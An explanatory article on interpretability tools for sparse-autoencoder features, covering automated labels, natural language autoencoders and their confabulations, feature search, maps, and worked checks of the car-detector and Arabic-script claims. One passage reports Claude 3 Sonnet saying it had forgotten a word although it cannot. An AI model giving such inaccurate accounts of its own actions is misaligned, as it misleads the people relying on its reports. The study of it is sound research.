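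Labels from Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method can vary greatly with the model that writes them. The method, which imitates the one Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, gives the labeling model up to 24 tokens around each of the feature's strongest activations, along with the most strongly activating token and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most. For one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The example shown beside both labels contains the word "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population, so Gemini may have described the token and GPT-4.1 nano its context. For another feature, OpenAI's o3 wrote a label that begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS", which seems to be part of the model's working notes.

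Some labels are too vague to be useful. Neuronpedia has a feature from Gemma 3 27B labeled "describing things", but the tokens whose logits it raises most include the Russian, Persian and Greek words for "for". Another Neuronpedia page has the label "seemingly random tokens in running text". Readers can at least tell from this label that the labeling model found no pattern, but they could mistake "describing things" for an explanation.

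Readers can request a new label from a model of their choice. People who embed a feature page in their own site can leave out the label if they want readers to judge the examples for themselves.

### How often labels are wrong

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random Neuronpedia features and their labels by hand. They found no coherent pattern in the examples for 155 of the features. For the other 45, they judged 23 labels accurate and 22 wrong, so only about one in nine of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

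The error rate of about half comes from only 45 features, so the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The 155 features without a pattern may matter more, because no labeling method can label them well. Either the dictionary contains many features that mean little to people, or the examples don't show what the features respond to, and in both cases a confident label will mislead the reader.

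Other labels are right about the general subject but too broad. Meng and colleagues describe a feature labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" whose strongest activation is always on the word "forever". Another, labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", responds most strongly to the word "lively", whether the passage is about a debate or a place. Meng and colleagues chose these cases to show the strengths of their own method, so they don't indicate how common such labels are.

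### A description for each activation

These methods all label a unit once and show the same label wherever the unit is active. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead describe the activations at a single token. They need no dictionary or fixed set of pages, because a reader can pick any token in any text and ask for a description.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the list of activations in place of one token, and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to produce the original activations. Its success is the fraction of variance explained:

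FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the list of activations, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average of h, and E is the average over many samples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing h̄ scores 0.

The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the words it writes, for the same reason that text inputs are hard to optimise. It writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

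This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some training runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. Both copies first learn from these descriptions, which brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

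The method was useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in other languages, in one case Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. This would have been hard to find by browsing feature pages without already suspecting that the user's native language mattered.

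Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description reflects something the model uses. Opus 4.6 had completed a rhyme with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the end of the previous line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

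A description is less convenient than a feature page in some ways. It has no stable address, and asking again can produce a different text because the verbalizer samples its words at random. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A description also covers only one moment, so a reader can't use it to see what else activates the same direction.

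### Using the verbalizer to label features

The verbalizer can also label dictionary features. Lin and Chanin gave it a feature's direction instead of a list of activations, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable label that matched the feature's top examples. They called the experiment unscientific and said they didn't know why it worked. Using the verbalizer is cheaper than running a frontier model, and nobody has to decide which examples to show it.

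Neuronpedia also added three ways to score ordinary labels with these models. The first feeds the label to the reconstructor and compares the result with the feature's direction, but the scores were almost always very low. The second compares the label's meaning with that of the verbalizer's text, and it worked passably. The third uses only the last paragraph of that text, and it worked slightly better because that paragraph happened to describe the token itself. The last two scores measure whether two automatic descriptions agree, and both descriptions could be wrong.

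Meng and colleagues trained a model to label features, using Neuronpedia labels that a language model had rated as good. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52% of a broad set of test features, compared with 2% before training. Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy here because the reference labels also came from a language model that had read examples. For the "forever" feature, the trained model wrote "forever", which fits the evidence better than Neuronpedia's label.

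### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false statements, which they call confabulations. A description of a text on Korean historical records, for example, might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which gave some reason to expect training to reduce false claims, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

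Later results were worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. The researchers also trained new autoencoders on three open models, and false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In one case, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell".

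Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment on the effect of the warm-up stage. The experimenters asked Claude to write false descriptions for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one autoencoder on those and another on ordinary descriptions. The final FVE was 0.68 with the false descriptions and 0.70 with the ordinary ones, but only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The second had started at 21%, so training for reconstruction made its claims less plausible. The false descriptions may have allowed nearly as good a reconstruction because they still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

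More encouragingly, when the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-up description, training removed it within 100 steps, because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Training thus removes statements that don't help reconstruction, but false statements can help. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the experiment relied on a language model to judge plausibility and didn't address whether its judgments were valid, but considers the result consistent with its conjecture that reconstruction doesn't select against false claims.

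Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction means the text contains enough information to pick out the activations, and that a false description can do that too. If everyone in an office calls a colleague from Ohio "the Texan", the nickname identifies the right person but is wrong about where they come from.

The case for the method is that its descriptions are useful. In tests by Lek and colleagues, a judging model that saw only a description answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions thus contain much correct information alongside false claims. Checking claims against the text is also an imperfect test of what the model represents. A judge checking the English message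 to Opus 4.6 might well have marked "the user is a native Russian speaker" as unsupported, yet that claim was the clue that led to the faulty data.

Lek and colleagues propose changing the training signal. Suppose a list of activations could point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and a true description rules out up and down. The reconstructor's best single guess is still zero, the average of the remaining directions, so the description earns no credit. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations and trains it to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy points to the upper right, a description that rules out up now helps the reconstructor settle on right.

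On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims and producing fewer writing defects. It still doesn't reward truth directly. Lek and colleagues considered checking descriptions against the source text during training, but thought this would discourage the verbalizer from reporting information that appears only in the activations.

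## Finding a unit among thousands or millions

Examples, logit weights and labels only help a reader who has found the right page. How hard it is to find that page depends mostly on how many units the collection has. The table shows how long one person would need to look at every unit for 30 seconds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Collection | Units | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary run A/1 (2023) | 4,096 | 34 hours |
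| Neurons of InceptionV1 | About 10,000 | 83 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 feature visualizer (2024) | 65,536 | 546 hours |
| The full GPT-4 dictionary | 16 million | 67 years |
| Neuronpedia (2026) | About 50 million | 208 years |

One person could page through InceptionV1's neurons in about two weeks, and Chris Olah set out to do something similar. Microscope as a whole was already too big for that, since its first nine models contained "hundreds of thousands of neurons", according to OpenAI (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). Feature lists for language models could become far longer, because OpenAI thinks that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

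Some feature lists are shorter than they look because many of the features are dead. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million features, 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones.

A reader who has an address from a paper can go straight to the page. Others need tools like those on Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, the entry page for OpenAI's model of Python code. It has a box for a feature's number, a button for a random feature, a label search, and a list that shows a preview when the reader hovers over an entry.

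### Grids, sorted lists and random pages

Microscope showed the neurons of a layer as a grid of small optimised images. People take in an image at a glance, so a reader could scan several hundred neurons in a few minutes and stop at anything odd. Readers could notice similar images even when the neurons' index numbers were far apart, which made families such as the curve detectors easier to spot.

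A reader scanning a grid relies on one small picture per neuron, which can be misleading. Someone looking for fur detectors might have skipped 4a:143 because one of its images seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads.

Grids don't work nearly as well for text. A page with one nine-token example for each of 512 features would contain more than 4,600 tokens of disconnected fragments. The 2023 browser therefore had a list that readers could sort by maximum activation or density. They could also view it in random order, which Bricken and colleagues recommended for judging their features. Random order gives every feature the same chance of coming up, including those active on only one token in a million.

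A random sample of feature pages is good for judging a dictionary as a whole. If 40 of 50 pages make sense, the share for all pages is probably between about 69% and 91%. The precision depends mainly on the number of pages read, so 50 pages are nearly as informative about 16 million features as about 4,096. But random order doesn't help a reader find a particular feature, because they would have to go through half the list on average.

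According to Willison, the home page of OpenAI's 2024 visualizer highlighted some interesting features, and an "I'm feeling lucky" button opened a random one. The button probably gave a fairer impression than the highlighted features, since OpenAI acknowledged that many of the features activate with no clear pattern. Both covered only the 65,536 features on the site, about 0.4% of the dictionary, so a reader who didn't find a concept there had learned almost nothing about whether the full dictionary contained it.

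### Starting from an input

Another approach is to start with a picture or a text and look up which units are active on it. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", a 2018 Distill article, listed the most active neurons at a given position in a photograph and showed an optimised image for each. The 2023 browser took this approach to language with 25 annotated texts, but readers couldn't add their own.

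Templeton and colleagues could run any prompt through the model, so their main search method became running a prompt and looking at the most active features. When they ran "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at the word "Bridge", the most active feature was the one for the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases with "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The automated labels made such a list quick to read.

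The most active features are often about punctuation, grammar or particular words instead of the concept the researcher has in mind. To filter these out, Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts, keeping the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and dropping those that were also active on prompts about something else. For example, to find features involved when the model describes itself, they asked it several questions about itself and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included some about robots, dangerous AI, consciousness and ghosts. They warned against reading much into this, since a model may use a feature for emotions when it explains that it has none.

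Filtering mattered even more for images, because some features are active on nearly all of them. After the researchers removed the features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was again the bridge feature. They also found a feature for security vulnerabilities by training a simple classifier on feature activations to separate secure from vulnerable code.

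Starting from an input can also lead to features that users might not think to search for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it said it had, although it can't. One of the features active just before the reply was for inner conflict. When they held that feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it.

### Activity and influence

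The most active features aren't necessarily the ones that determine the answer. Templeton and colleagues showed this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer, Sonnet has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, then to Sacramento. A feature for the Lakers was the 70th most active on the prompt, and one for California was 97th, yet both were among the five features with the largest effect on the answer when ablated.

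Ablating every active feature is slow. With up to 300 active features per token, a 15-token prompt could need 4,500 runs of the model. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used a cheaper estimate, called attribution, to decide which features to ablate:

attribution_i = f_i(x) · (d_i · g)

Here f_i(x) is the feature's activation and d_i is its direction. The gradient, g, measures how fast the gap between the scores of two answers would change as each number in the residual stream increased. If raising a feature's activation by 1 would widen the gap between "Sacramento" and "Albany" by 0.2, and its activation is 5, its attribution is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The same gradient calculation works for every feature.

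On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with only three of the ten most active features. Across this prompt and one other, attribution correlated with the ablation effect at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different second answer in place of "Albany", the method sometimes found general features for trivia questions or place names. On other prompts it found only features for the input or the output, possibly because the intermediate steps happened before or after the one layer they studied. The later attribution graphs cover many layers, so they can also lead a reader to the features behind a particular answer.

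### When a search finds nothing

A failed search may mean that the dictionary has no feature for the concept. Templeton and colleagues tested this by running short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active features on the last token. A person then judged from the automated labels whether any was specifically about the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because a borough's feature would count as missing if its label was vague.

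Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how common it was in the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features for the same chance.

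Even then, the model may represent the concept by combining broader features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining a feature for "large non-capital city" with one for "in New York state." If a reader searches for "New York City" and finds no page for it, the model may still have the concept.

### Searching by label

Neuronpedia users can run their own text and see which features are active on it. They can also search the feature labels across the whole site or within one release, model or dictionary. The search ranks labels by how similar they are in meaning to the query. With label search, users don't have to think of a text that activates the feature, and they can search many layers and models at once.

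Search results can only be as good as the labels. A search for "forever" may rank the feature for that word too low because its label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and a search for "plural nouns" may return a hundred features with no sign of how they differ. Missing features are a bigger problem than wrong matches, because readers can usually spot a wrong match by opening its page but can't tell when a bad label has kept the right feature out of the results.

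Searching by running a text through the model doesn't depend on labels, so a reader can use each kind of search to check the other. If a label search for sarcasm finds nothing, the reader can run a few sarcastic sentences and look at the features that activate on all of them.

### Maps

A map places similar things near one another, so a reader can find something without knowing what to call it. In 2019, researchers introduced the activation atlas, which mapped a whole layer of InceptionV1. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged the million recordings on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. They then made an optimised image for each average and labelled it with the class that the average supported most.

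In one layer's atlas, a reader can move from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. The atlas shows neurons in combination, which is how the network mostly uses them. The researchers also used it to find the network's mistakes. One cell that supported "great white shark" seemed to contain the red stitching of a baseball, and pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale could make the network call it a great white shark. Similar tricks with other classes worked on about two in five photographs.

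An atlas doesn't replace pages for individual units. Its cells are averages that would change with a different sample of photographs, so they can't serve as permanent references. Atlases are also hard to compare, even between two slightly different networks.

The UMAP in the 2023 browser instead had a point for each dictionary feature, so a reader could look near a broad feature in A/0 for related, more specialized features in A/1. Bricken and colleagues made another map that also included A/2. It had tight clusters for base64 and Arabic script, which they took as confirmation that features with related meanings have similar directions.

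Templeton and colleagues used the same idea on a larger scale, but described the surroundings of only three chosen features. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. The map also showed that larger dictionaries split some features and added others. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake features had no counterpart in the smallest.

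The neighbors of an immunology feature formed clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, vaccines and legal immunity, with the legal cluster well apart from the rest. The neighbors of an inner conflict feature didn't separate into clean clusters, though balancing tradeoffs and feeling guilty were in different areas. Three hand-picked neighborhoods can't show how orderly the rest of the dictionary is. The researchers called exploration at this scale an unsolved problem.

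### What a flat map distorts

A flat map of the directions in A/1 has to get many distances wrong, because the directions have 512 dimensions. In that many dimensions, 513 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane at most three can. In a square, for instance, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides.

UMAP prioritizes keeping close neighbors together, so a small, tight cluster is usually more reliable than the distance between two clusters. But Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that similar features may look separate and unrelated ones may look like a group. With many thousands of features, the points also overlap.

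These errors come from the drawing, and a reader can avoid them by listing the features with the highest cosine similarity to a given one. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness this way, in the original space, and used such lists to find new features. But a list of neighbors gives no overview, and it helps only a reader who already has one good feature.

### Three recent systems

*ConceptViz* combines label search with a map and is one of the few such systems that people outside the project have tested. A user types in a concept, and GPT-4o can suggest a more precise wording. The system then recommends one of the 26 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one per layer. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels best match the query, ranks the layers by how many features each contributes to each set, and averages the three ranks. Averaging keeps a layer from being recommended just because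 it has a few excellent matches or many loose ones.

In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant", picked layer 4 and opened feature 983, which was labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The system ranks example passages both by activation and by similarity to the label, so passages where the two rankings differ stand out. One passage activated the feature strongly but had little to do with the label because the "plant" in it was a factory, so the feature apparently responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

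In another demonstration, a user looked for features related to feature 6610, which responds to superheroes. The system listed other features that were active on names such as Superman and Batman. One of them, 9638, was also active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or the Chinese hero Sun Wukong, so the user concluded that it responds to characters from entertainment franchises.

Twelve computer science students tested the system. They had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, with the lowest for how easy the system was to learn. The study didn't compare the system with a simpler tool, such as a plain search box, and all the participants already knew something about sparse autoencoders. The ratings show that the students liked the system, which is weaker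 evidence of its usefulness than a measured improvement in how quickly or accurately they found features.

One participant complained that the map didn't clearly separate features that matched the query from those that didn't. This is probably because the system calculates the layout in advance, without the query. Unlike the Anthropic maps, this one places features by the meaning of their labels and ignores their directions, so two features with the same wrong label would appear side by side. Calculating the layout is the main obstacle to larger dictionaries. The team worked with 16,384 features per layer, though search and display stayed responsive in tests with up to a million.

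Yan and colleagues addressed the distortion in SAE Semantic Explorer. The tool uses dictionaries with about 65,000 features for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, or some 1.7 million in total. The user loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool retrieves only the features whose labels match them with a similarity above 0.5.

It then shows a UMAP map next to a graph made with ball mapper, a method that covers the features with overlapping balls of a fixed radius in the original space. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if their balls share a feature. For example, if four features lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 6 and the radius is 1.5, a ball around 0 contains the first two features, a ball around 2 contains the second and third, and a ball around 6 contains only the last. The graph then has two connected nodes and one on its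 own. The connections stay the same however the nodes are arranged on the screen.

Two features about music albums were nearest neighbors in the original space but not on the UMAP map. The graph had them in the same node. In the middle layers, the map showed two large clusters where the graph showed many smaller ones. One node in the graph, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

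Following connected nodes in the graph can take a reader far from the starting point. In the example, positions 0 and 2 are connected although they are farther apart than the radius. Yan and colleagues follow such a path from mathematics to computer science, and its two ends may have little in common. The graph also depends on the radius, which the tool shrinks until no node has more than five features, a limit the user can change. Yan and colleagues present selected cases and no user study, and they name the quality of the automated labels as a key limitation because a feature with a bad label never reaches the graph.

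A third tool, SAEfarer, doesn't require users to have a concept to search for. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built it for text classifiers, whose users often want to know why the model makes mistakes. Their example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its dictionary has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

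SAEfarer ranks the features by what the model does with the articles that activate them:

score_i = (articles that activate feature i and show the chosen error) / (articles that activate feature i)

Suppose a feature is active on 200 articles, 30 of which are science and technology articles that the model misclassifies as business. The feature's score for that error is 15%. Users can also rank features by correct answers or by mistakes of any kind. A feature that is active on only two articles can reach 50% with a single mistake, so the table also shows how often each feature is active. Kerrigan and colleagues note that the ranking counts a weak activation as much as a strong one, and that it shows only that a feature and an error occur together.

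Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each explored the news model for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings helpful, but most also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and three wanted to search for features by token. Some participants found features with high error rates but couldn't tell from the short examples whether the model or the dataset's category was wrong. One participant liked the tool but thought the quality of the dictionaries would limit its usefulness.

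## Reading one page to test a claim

People often open a feature page to test a claim from a paper or from a label they found by searching. Whether the page can settle the claim depends on which panels the builder included. One claim from 2020 and one from 2023 show how much the available panels changed.

### The car detector

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope describes unit 4c:447 as a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). This description contains four claims. Three are about what each unit responds to, and the fourth is that the network computes the car detector from the other two units.

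To check the first claim, a reader opens the page for 4c:447 and looks at the photographs that activate it most. If they all show cars, that is some evidence for the claim, but most photographs of cars also contain wheels, windows, shiny paint and road, and the unit might respond to any of these. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, raises the same doubt about 4b:409, whose top photographs show dogs' heads. It could be a snout detector that covers a large area, or a detector for a type of fur found only on heads. The unit's optimised image has snout, eyes and fur arranged together, which Olah takes as confirmation that it responds to something more like a whole head. In the optimised image for 4c:447, the reader would look for the parts of a car in roughly the right places, rather than a patch of shiny metal.

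Olah and colleagues thought these two panels together already made quite a strong argument. The optimised image shows what causes the activation, and the photographs show whether the unit also responds to something else in practice. The later tests with people make this look optimistic, since optimised images didn't help participants find the cause of a response any more than photographs did. Microscope's photographs also came only from the top of each unit's range, so a reader could miss a second meaning at weaker activations. This is a real possibility in this network, where unit 4e:55 responds to both the fronts of cars and cat faces.

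The reader then has to do the same for 4b:373 and 4b:237 because, as Olah puts it, nobody can understand the weights without first understanding the neurons. If 4b:373 responded to any dark circle, the weight between it and 4c:447 would not change, but it would be wrong to describe 4c:447 as "built from a wheel detector".

Microscope provides almost no evidence about the fourth claim. Its graph shows that layer 4b feeds layer 4c, which makes the claim possible, but not how strongly any unit affects another. That requires the weights, which the Distill articles put on separate pages. The weights show that 4c:447 responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. This supports the claim and adds the arrangement, which OpenAI's sentence omits. The diagram by Olah and colleagues also includes a third input, 4b:491, so the sentence leaves out at least one of the main parts.

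Some responses are still hard to predict from the weights. A picture of a bicycle leaning against a house, below a window, also has wheels at the bottom and a window at the top. Whether 4c:447 responds to it depends on the other inputs and on the exact sizes of the weights. The easiest way to find out is to run the picture through the network, which Microscope users couldn't do on the site.

Readers also could not remove a unit. Olah describes an experiment on another circuit in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The equivalent test here would be to remove 4b:373 and measure how much the response of 4c:447 to cars falls. Without that test, "built from" means only that the connections exist and make sense.

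Single pages also make it hard to see that the network spreads the car signal over 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241. Someone who opened one of those pages first might well call the unit a dog detector and miss that it helps to represent cars.

### The Arabic-script feature

The 2023 claim is that A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Bricken and colleagues picked this feature partly because it is easy to test. A short program can recognize Arabic characters from their codes, but a program that recognizes text about fantasy games would be difficult to write. They say they cherry-picked their worked examples for this reason, so a typical feature would be harder to check.

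Their program, which they call a proxy, gives each token a score:

score = log [ P(token | Arabic script) / P(token) ]

The score is positive when the token is more common in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. For example, a token that makes up 0.002% of all text but 1% of Arabic-script text is 500 times as common there, so it scores about 6.2.

The first check is specificity, or whether the text is Arabic when the feature is active. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, a share more than 600 times as large. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share in the training data, so weak activations still favor Arabic script, although most of them are on other text.

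Some of these apparent errors may come from the proxy. For a similar Hebrew feature, A/1/416, many of the strong activations that the proxy counted as wrong were on spaces and punctuation, which Hebrew shares with other scripts. The percentages come from the article's own analysis, but a reader with only the feature page can do a rough version of the same check by going through the activation intervals and seeing where non-Arabic examples start to appear.

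The next test is sensitivity, or whether the feature is active when the text is Arabic. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. The correlation falls if the feature misses Arabic text or is active on other text, so it measures both sensitivity and specificity.

Other features account for some of the misses, as A/1/3134 does for "al-". The tokenizer also splits many Arabic letters, such as ث, into two tokens, one for each byte. A/1/3399 is active on the first token of a split letter, and A/1/3450 typically only on the second. The examples on the page for A/1/3450 include neighboring tokens, so a reader can spot some of these gaps there. But the browser selects examples by the feature's activation, so they reveal little about Arabic passages where the feature is inactive.

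Tests on larger dictionaries suggest that this blind spot matters. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Among 1,347 features with automated labels scoring at least 0.9, all from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

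Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures. In a blinded comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages may be too high, because the method leaves out rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Readers can run a small version of the test on Neuronpedia by typing in a few passages that ought to activate the feature.

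The third check is the feature's output. In the histogram of logit weights for A/1/3450, most tokens cluster around zero, and a much smaller group lies far to the right. That group consists of Arabic characters and the first tokens of Arabic characters that are split across several tokens. Ablation results are consistent with the weights. In one short passage where the feature is active on every token, removing it made the predictions of all the Arabic tokens worse and improved only the prediction of the period. The effect was larger where the feature was more active, but it remained at about half the feature's maximum activation.

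Bricken and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder had found a neuron that already responded to Arabic. Among every neuron's 20 strongest examples, they found only one in Arabic, and 18 of that neuron's other examples were in English. The feature's direction is also spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative, so the feature lowers those neurons' activations.

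The neuron whose activations correlate best with the Arabic feature's is A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up a small fraction of its examples, and many of the tokens whose logits it raises most are Russian or Korean. The same neuron is the closest match for the Hebrew feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that sharing one neuron among languages is a sensible way for a network to save space, because a text is rarely in two of these languages at once. Someone browsing only this transformer's neurons would have had almost no chance of finding the Arabic feature.

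Finally, transformer B has a similar feature. The closest match is B/1/1334, whose activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of A/1/3450, and it is, if anything, more specific to Arabic at weak activations. The match makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence that the feature is universal, since the two transformers have the same design and learned from the same data.

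The table gives the same measurements for the other three features that Bricken and colleagues examined closely.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Closest neuron | Match in transformer B | Correlation with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | A/neurons/489 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | A/neurons/67 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | A/neurons/489 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
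| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | A/neurons/470 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, A/1/3817. The DNA proxy is too strict and rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space, although the feature correctly activates on it. A poor match with a computed test is therefore a reason to read the examples where the two disagree before rejecting the claim.

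The claim about A/1/3450 holds up well, except that the feature is one of several the dictionary needs to cover Arabic script.

### Two matching features with different weights

The PLOS One features from the two transformers, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, have activations with a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated and agree only on the period that follows "pone". A reader who compared only the lists of tokens on their pages could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the features are unrelated.

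This happens because the transformer has to fit the effects on thousands of tokens into a residual stream of 128 numbers. In the earlier example, three directions lie on a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each stands for a token, a feature that writes along the first direction gets a weight of 1 for the first token and −0.5 for each of the others, although it is unrelated to them. The accidental −0.5 weights are interference weights. In a real transformer, interference weights depend on how training happened to arrange the tokens, which differs between random initializations.

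Nearly every token's weight is interference, so interference dominates the correlation. Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, and all the weights are random with a standard deviation of 1, except that the period has a weight of 10 in both models. The period then adds only about 0.01 to the correlation (10 × 10 / 10,000). Two lists of 10,000 random numbers typically have a correlation of about that size by chance, positive or negative, so the total can easily be negative. Even the Arabic features, which share a whole group of raised tokens, have logit weights with a correlation of only 0.23.

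Bricken and colleagues found a better comparison, which uses only the tokens that actually come next in real text:

attribution = (activation at a token) × (logit weight of the token that follows it)

The token after "pone" is a period, so the two features' odd weights for other tokens don't affect their attributions here. Across the dictionaries, features with similar activations also tended to have similar attributions.

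This explanation was a hypothesis in 2023. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the pattern in a network that has to copy 100 numbers through a layer of only 20. When they trained it twice, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the accidental weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a second, more realistic version, the useful and accidental weights overlapped in size, as they seem to for the base64 feature, so ignoring small weights is not always enough to separate the two. Olah, Turner and Conerly present these results as preliminary.

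Even a feature's largest logit weights can be interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One of its features responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest logit weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Someone who read only the logit weights might mistake it for another Arabic-script feature. Removing these weights one at a time and measuring the change in the model's loss showed that they do nothing useful, and that some make the predictions worse.

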